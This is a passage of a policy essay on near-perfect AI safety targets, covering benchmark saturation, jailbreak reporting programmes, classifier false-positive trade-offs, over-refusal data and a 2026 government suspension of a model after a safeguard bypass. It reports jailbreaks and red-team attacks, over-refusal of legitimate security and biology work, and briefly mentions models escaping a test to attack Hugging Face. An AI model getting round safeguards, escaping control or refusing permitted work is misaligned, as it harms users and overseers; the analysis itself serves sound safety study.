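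The damage was worse where a target covered only part of the work. One hospital met its limit on waiting times for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years. Auditors also found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody knows how common such practices were, because the government had set up few checks to detect them.

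A language model's safety score depends on which subjects the test covers. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the older Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Nearly all the difference came from illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had only just added. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of those requests, and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%.

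Without the new category, the two models would have looked about equally safe. Anthropic added it and published the lower score when no regulator required either model to reach a particular score. If the law had set a pass mark of 98%, adding the category would have changed the result from a pass to a fail. A developer in that position would need unusual honesty to write the extra questions. A regulator that wants a pass mark should therefore choose the subjects itself, and shouldn't pass a model that fails a quarter of the time in one subject, even if its average is good.

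### Scores near the ceiling

Almost every new model eventually gets almost everything right on developers' own tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 98.76% harmless responses for Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In the same year, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that recent models handled its standard test of forbidden requests "close to perfectly". It concluded that the test was no longer useful for measuring progress and planned to stop publishing it.

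Both companies have since made their tests harder. Anthropic added more difficult safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI built its replacement test from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Harder tests are better for finding faults, but they can lower a model's score when the model hasn't got worse, or keep the score level when the model has improved. A law that set a required score without specifying the test questions would therefore discourage developers from making their tests harder.

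OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains some of the highest figures. The model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in emails, web pages and similar material, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had that same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time. On attempts by users to override a developer's instructions, the model scored 99.99%. OpenAI calls this second test saturated and has dropped two older prompt injection tests for the same reason.

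The same document contains a stricter measure for jailbreaks. OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This makes a score close to 100% much harder to reach, and it matches what a persistent attacker does. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It now warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

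In 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. In another test, a version of the model without safety training ran simulated influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified that result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

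That judgement is reasonable, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. But it leaves the developer to decide when a test has stopped being informative, whether the score is reassuring or alarming. A developer could limit that discretion by naming the replacement test in advance. It could also keep running retired tests alongside the new ones, since a model that suddenly fails an easy test has a serious problem.

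### Failures nobody finds or reports

A near-perfect record can also mean that nobody looked hard for failures. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

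The evidence supported the engineers. Feynman cites a safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer thought a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be possible with great care. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 1 in 8. Officials told Feynman that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. By the end of the programme, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

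Challenger shows how a requirement can replace an estimate when an organisation has already promised success, though it isn't a clean example of a target distorting a measurement, because nobody had set NASA a legal pass mark. AI companies face a milder version of this problem whenever they report that they found nothing. Anthropic wrote of Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and the value of that statement depends on how long and how skilfully people searched.

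Many large British building contractors have adopted the strictest possible safety target, "zero harm" or "zero accidents", as a slogan or a formal policy. *UK Construction Safety: A Zero Paradox?* (2017), by Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty, compares deaths and serious injuries at large contractors with and without such policies, adjusting for the amount of business each firm did. Workers on zero-policy projects appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. Sherratt and Dainty rightly urge caution. Deaths are few, and firms that do more dangerous work may be more likely to adopt the slogan. The comparison is weak evidence that the policies cause accidents, and it doesn't support the claim that they prevent them.

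They looked at severe accidents partly because firms can't easily hide those. Lesser injuries are more likely to go unreported, since a worker who reports a cut hand on a zero-harm site spoils the record for everyone. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) measured this underreporting at 38 construction companies in the United States by comparing each company's official injury log with medical claims from the same workers. Companies whose employees thought management cared about safety had left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 81% at companies whose employees thought management didn't care. The companies with the worst attitude to safety could therefore have recorded the fewest injuries.

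Jailbreak reports are AI's closest equivalent to an injury log, and most developers make them hard to file. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to buttons in its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

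OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without permission, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's covers all findings. It isn't clear whether researchers may warn a rival developer if the same jailbreak works on its model.

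Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that it protects companies' reputations more than the public. Lawyers may also prefer that companies not answer unwelcome emails, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. That could be why Barton-Cooper's email went unanswered, but an overworked safety team would explain it just as well.

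Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with hacking differently. Since the US government's intervention over Fable 5, anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing a date with the company. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from biological weapons is hardly smaller than the risk from hacking. If they are right, a demand for near-perfect security made Anthropic more open about its failures, which is the opposite of what happened on the building sites. However, the demand concerned a failure that was already public, so the company could no longer hide it.

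If officials treat every reported jailbreak as a broken promise, a developer does best by receiving as few reports as possible. But a developer judged by how quickly it repairs each weakness can use reports to show good work. US aviation has taken a similar approach since 1976. Pilots can send NASA confidential reports of their own mistakes, and the FAA generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on one that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. It would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

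### Targets that improved performance

Strict targets sometimes improve performance. The English government originally promised that no patient would spend more than four hours in an emergency department, then relaxed the target to 98% of patients because a few need longer for medical reasons. Bevan and Hood give examples of cheating, but they also report a real improvement. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments.

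Hospitals gamed this target too. Some brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured them, and some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was ready to start the clock. But Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the policy shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and cut their death rate by about 14%. They estimated this from the unusual number of patients who left just before the four hours were up. Although doctors had clearly changed their decisions to meet the deadline, and admitted some patients who could have gone home, the evidence suggested that the shorter waits saved lives.

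A comparison of England and Scotland supports the view that targets can help. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) studied waiting times for planned operations in England, which had strict targets and heavy penalties, and in Scotland, which did not. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected other care or that patients left in worse health. Some eye patients did lose their sight, but this evidence suggests their cases weren't typical.

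Waiting time has an advantage over refusal rate as a target, because a shorter wait is most of what patients want. A hospital that gets patients through in under four hours has helped them, even if it did so to improve its star rating. Refusing 95% of a list of dangerous questions helps nobody unless the chatbot also refuses dangerous questions that aren't on the list.

Bevan and Hood propose reducing gaming by making the measurement less predictable, with random checks and visits by inspectors, even though that makes the system less transparent. The Chinese regulator has partly done this by bringing its own questions and not explaining its verdicts. That makes it harder to train for the exam, but it also leaves an honest company guessing what to repair and gives the agencies something to sell. A regulator could largely avoid these problems by keeping the questions secret but telling a company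 which subjects it failed.

OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra from an automated attacker it had not used to generate training data. Astra still refused a high share of the requests, so its training had taught it to resist more than known attacks. Chinese assessors could run the same check on the 95% test by withholding half of each question bank from the people who train the model.

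## What the last percent costs users

A developer whose model still answers a few harmful requests can always block more of them by making it refuse more requests of every kind. The model then scores higher on forbidden questions, but more people with harmless questions go without answers.

### Moving the cut-off

A safety classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a cut-off. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about how a toxin damages cells. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the classifier blocks more of both.

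Suppose a service receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, blocks 0.5% of harmless requests | 99 | 1 | About 5,000 |
| Catches 99.9%, blocks 3% of harmless requests | 99.9 | 0.1 | About 30,000 |

At the first cut-off, the classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. The stricter cut-off blocks about one more harmful request and 25,000 more harmless ones. The number of harmless requests blocked rises so steeply because the last harmful requests look the most like ordinary questions.

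For most harms, the stricter cut-off costs far more than the damage it prevents. If each mistaken block costs the user $1 of lost time, the stricter cut-off costs about $28,000 for each extra harmful request it stops. That isn't worthwhile if the request would have produced a scam email that cost its victims $500, although the first cut-off, at about $50 per harmful request, was. But if one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to the release of a dangerous pathogen, the stricter cut-off is worth having as long as a release would do more than about $280 million of damage, and a pandemic would do far more than that.

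The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the expected damage from answering a harmful one, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If blocking a harmless request costs $1 and answering a harmful one costs $500, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. If answering a harmful request costs $1 million, the threshold drops to about 1 in a million. A developer who fears a pandemic can therefore have good reason to block a question that is almost certainly innocent.

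### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on classifiers shows how much the trade-off between the two errors can improve. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first versions in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so that the second can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

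The prototype was designed to put robustness first. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions about weapons in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

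The team brought that figure down to about 1.74% under the same constitution by using better training data, a longer list of permitted subjects and new cut-offs. A version that covered only chemical weapons reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

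The team chose these cut-offs by limiting false positives first. For example, it allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on one set of ordinary conversations, then took the highest catch rate it could get within that limit. A near-certain target fixes the catch rate first, and users face however many false positives result, unless the target is paired with a limit on them, such as China's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions.

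A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presented a design that needs much less computation. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing anyone, because an alarm only means that the larger classifier checks the conversation. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000.

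Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before. But when they measured an older type of system themselves, it refused 0.073%, so refusals fell by closer to a third. Computing use fell much more, by over 96%.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. The upper bound on the true rate after a single failure in n attempts is 4.7/n, so the new system's rate could still be slightly worse than the old one's.

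### The wide margin around Fable 5

Better classifiers reduced blocking only for a while. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and the new model could do real scientific work, so H in the rule above had gone up.

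The part of this that the company can adjust is the safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. It chose a wide margin for the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Biologists would still have gone without Fable 5 during that time, and programmers and lawyers would have lost it for no reason. That is a good defence of a wide margin at launch, but it gets weaker the longer the margin stays wide.

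An outside test from June gives an idea of how wide it was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam. The classifier blocked 43 of them:

- all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes
- 11 of 15 in virology
- 9 of 15 in college chemistry
- 8 of 15 in college medicine
- none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

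Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but a classifier that blocked only half of such biology questions would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of blocking all 15. Oddly, the classifier blocked fewer questions in virology than in school biology, even though virology is closer to the danger. It was apparently reacting more to the subject than to the risk.

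Users complained just as strongly about the safeguards on computer security, despite the clean result on exam questions. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These anecdotes don't show how often harmless requests are blocked. They fit the exam results if the classifier reacts to practical work but not to textbook knowledge.

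At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, without telling the users affected. It estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit applied by mistake does more damage than a mistaken open refusal, because users who don't know the answer is worse than usual have no reason to look elsewhere.

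Anthropic then widened the margin for computer security again. To get Fable 5 back on the market after the US government's intervention, it added the classifier aimed at Amazon's reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned in July, some users complained of more restricted coding and blocks on basic biology questions.

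Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. If people asked the same mix of questions before and after, roughly 85% of the requests blocked earlier were ones Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it didn't publish how many it misses, so outsiders can't compare the benefit to users with any loss in safety.

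### Defenders, biologists and patients

How much a mistaken block hurts a user depends on what they get instead. A student whose giraffe question goes to Opus 4.8 will probably still get the right answer. In the outside test, which used Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 returned an error message instead, and one such error can stop a long automated job. Someone designing a drug loses more than the student does. Anthropic says its own protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of the job with Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. Since August, patients have been able to ask Fable 5 about symptoms and test results, and clinicians can use it for more of their work. But requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

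It is hard to help biologists without helping attackers because their work overlaps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Researchers have measured the same problem more carefully among people who defend computer networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests that students made during a US competition in which they defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs.

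Those figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so they are somewhat higher than a count of flat refusals would be. The models are also old, and the study didn't isolate the effect of separate classifiers, so most of the problem may come from the models' training. Still, the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

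Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders' side), and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention authorization mainly when they are asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and sent the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself had increased refusals. The researchers call this a failure to take authorization into account. Treating such claims with suspicion is also reasonable, because attackers can make them too, and a model that accepted them all would be easy to fool.

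A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which may fail without anyone noticing and leave the system exposed.

### Where blocked users go

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company's security team asked a leading American model for help, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to the company's account in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Sherman (2026) reports that the attackers were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

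Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models. His business depends on such models, so he was likely to say this. But the refusal did happen, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that switching models delayed the response. Most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

In June, David Sacks explained the government's demand that Anthropic fix or withdraw Fable 5. After the attack, he complained that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Both complaints make sense separately, but a developer can't satisfy them with the same classifier, because closing every reported bypass will turn away more people like Hugging Face's security team.

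Attackers can also switch models. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored hackers who lost access to leading commercial models moved their research to unrestricted models on their own machines. Attackers who don't want to run a model themselves can look for a commercial one with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI's price estimates suggest that bypassing those safeguards may cost very little.

A simple model shows what this does to the total risk. Let b be the share of attackers that the safeguards stop, and let w be the share of the original harm that those attackers can still do with the next-best tool. If all of them switch, the share of harm that remains is

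(1 − b) + b × w

If there is no useful alternative (w = 0), raising b from 99% to 99.9% cuts the remaining harm from 1% to 0.1%. If the alternative is 60% as useful (w = 0.6), the same increase cuts it only from 60.4% to 60.04%. The last percent of blocking therefore removes most of the remaining harm when the model offers something unique, and very little of it when it doesn't. Harmless users lose the same amount in both cases.

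The classifier Anthropic built in June is close to the second case. Since weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, blocking it denied attackers very little and interrupted programmers more often. Biology may be close to the first case. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is right, w is small and a wide margin is much easier to justify.

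The value of w also changes. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2 is about as capable as Opus 4.8, the model to which Fable 5 sends blocked computer security questions. As open models improve, attackers lose less by switching to them, so a strict cut-off on today's model mostly delays attackers. The delay can still help if defenders use it to repair their systems, but they may need the model for that work.

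Users can switch to another model for only part of a task. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to test the safeguards on Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to produce working attacks on known software flaws. It succeeded in four sessions, always with help from a second, less capable model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic found that the testers had asked Fable 5.1 only for things its policy allows, such as educational explanations and small general-purpose programs. Moving the cut-off far enough to block such requests would also block a large amount of ordinary programming.

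Evidence about how many harmless users leave is poor. The security news site teiss carried a report that restrictions could drive American companies' customers to Chinese rivals, but this is a fear rather than a measurement. After the government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to reverse the decision. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their warning that the restrictions could weaken American defences. They were objecting to losing the models entirely, but a defender whose requests the classifier always blocks is in much the same position.

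When users leave, the developer also stops seeing their traffic. The developer can study suspicious activity and ban accounts on its own service, but it can do neither when someone runs an open model at home. Fable 5 probably keeps some people from leaving by passing requests to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing them.

### Better classifiers and verified access

People who favour strict safeguards can reply that a more accurate classifier would change the numbers in the worked example. It can catch 99.9% of harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, as Anthropic managed when it cut refusals from 44% of traffic to 1.74% under the same constitution.

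Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is more recent evidence for this reply. In Anthropic's tests, its classifiers flagged essentially every example of harmful hacking and blocked significantly less defensive programming than Fable 5's. It also held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security safeguards.

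Part of that improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks it from looking for them in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. This is sensible, but it means the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier has become. Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless work than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking.

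In its most flattering result, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's standard test when it had no added instructions. But Anthropic ran the test without the production classifiers, so the result wouldn't reflect the experience of a biologist whose every question goes to another model. The test does isolate the effect of safety instructions. When Anthropic added the ones from its consumer app, harmless responses to harmful prompts rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.34%. That is a good trade-off, and much better than the last step in the worked example.

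Verified access uses information outside the request to help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 extra harmless requests blocked in the example came from laboratories and security firms that the developer had vetted. Letting those through would cut the extra refusals by four-fifths, and the classifier could stay just as strict for everyone else. Vetting is also more reliable than a user's claim of authorization, because an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" but would find it harder to pass a background check.

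Anthropic runs one such programme for computer security and another for the life sciences. In September, the life sciences programme had only just enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards, was available only to a set of US organisations. A large drug company can wait for approval and has staff to fill in the forms, but a student, a small hospital or a company already under attack may lack the time or the staff. Vetting also makes approved accounts a new target, since an attacker who steals one gets the looser safeguards too.

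Developers can use a better classifier to block fewer harmless requests, to catch more harmful ones, or to release a more dangerous model with the same number of mistakes. Anthropic did some of each in 2026. If a rule required a 99.9% catch rate and ignored false positives, a developer still at 99% would have to use all of the improvement to catch more harmful requests, even in subjects where the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

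## How regulators act when a guarantee is expected

No law specified how reliable Fable 5's safeguards had to be, so when US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers had got past them, the officials had to decide for themselves whether to tolerate one bypass. The model was offline about a day later. American food regulators had the opposite problem for decades, because Congress had barred them from allowing any amount of a cancer-causing additive.

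Critics of near-certain targets expect officials to treat any failure as a total failure, protect themselves from blame, refuse to name an acceptable failure rate, and settle matters in private. The two cases test these predictions under very different conditions, since the food law had an absolute written standard and the Fable 5 officials had none.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so its case for selling Fable 5 to everyone depended on the safeguards.

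Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. However, Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that Xander Davies of the British institute announced "substantial progress" towards one on launch day. Even so, the government had approved the release, according to one person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

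On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and accounts differ on why he called. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the subject came up on a call about something else, and that Jassy was also worried about other companies' models. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

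Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to check the findings, and afterwards felt they had "proof".

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

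### What officials asked for

The letter was the only written demand. Officials made the earlier ones by telephone, and accounts of those calls differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. David Sacks said officials offered a choice between a fix and a withdrawal, and ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes him as saying of chief executive Dario Amodei, "Dario refused." Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said it had never refused to fix anything.

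The two versions are closer than they look, because a company can switch off a model in 90 minutes but can't train and test a new classifier in that time. On that afternoon, "fix or withdraw" therefore meant withdraw. Lutnick seems to have understood it that way. When Amodei called to say that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). No published account of the calls mentions a failure rate, a level of severity or a test that Fable 5 could have passed.

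The letter gave a legal reason that had little to do with how well the safeguards worked. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services getting hold of the models. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official gave another condition, that the model stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic couldn't have met that condition by improving Fable 5.

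Officials came closest to demanding a guarantee the following week. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that talks in Washington had ended without a deal, and that a person briefed on them said Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic "fully resolving" the jailbreak concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. If those accounts are accurate, officials were asking for something no AI developer knows how to build.

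### Who was right about the bypass

Sacks argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a way around its guardrails as minor. His argument is reasonable, because if a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, its developer should expect officials to be alarmed when the safeguards fail. Besides Amazon's report, officials were relying on the NSA, which had told them it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that, two days before the order, Amodei had written that governments should block or reverse the release of models that didn't meet "high standards of safety", so some officials may have thought they were following his advice.

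Anthropic replied that the bypass had let through almost nothing of value. In its tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. The company said the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

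On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about what Amazon had found. Other researchers can easily repeat its comparison, and the government published nothing to contradict it. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which would have been far more serious, but they gave no public evidence of this.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A more malicious user might have obtained more through the same weakness, so the comparison doesn't settle whether officials were right to worry. Officials couldn't find out in an afternoon whether that was possible. Their uncertainty is a fair defence of a short suspension, but a much weaker one of keeping Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks while experts from both sides examined it.

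### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, decided the first changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

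The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes more sense if officials cared most about who had access than if they were mainly worried about a hole in the safeguards.

The "over 99%" that Anthropic announced for its new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report. The company said that in the other cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many attempts it made, but about 300 without a failure would have been enough to support the claim.

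Anthropic and a US official gave different accounts of what the government's testers at CAISI concluded. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", while the official told Axios that CAISI had rejected the company's first changes. Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be much stronger than any competitor's and still have a flaw that testers want fixed. But if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the model can't have been kept offline because its safeguards were weak overall.

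In his letter of June 30, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises as the basis for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

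In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with other companies on a shared voluntary standard and the jailbreak severity scale.

Officials began by demanding a fix or a withdrawal and ended with one repaired weakness and a list of duties. That is probably better for public safety than the original demand, because it is possible to check whether Anthropic gave evaluators early access but not whether a model is free of undiscovered jailbreaks. The problem with the settlement is that "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything, so neither Anthropic nor its customers know whether the next minor bypass will take the model offline again. Fox Business'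 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

### A food law with no room for failure

Under the Delaney clause, part of a 1958 US law on food additives, no additive counted as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals that ate it, however small the dose or the risk. In 1960 Congress passed a similar clause for colourings, including those in cosmetics.

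The rule was easier to defend in 1958 than later. Scientists had identified few causes of cancer and didn't know of a safe dose for any of them. Their instruments were also crude, so a chemical they could detect in food was usually there in a substantial amount.

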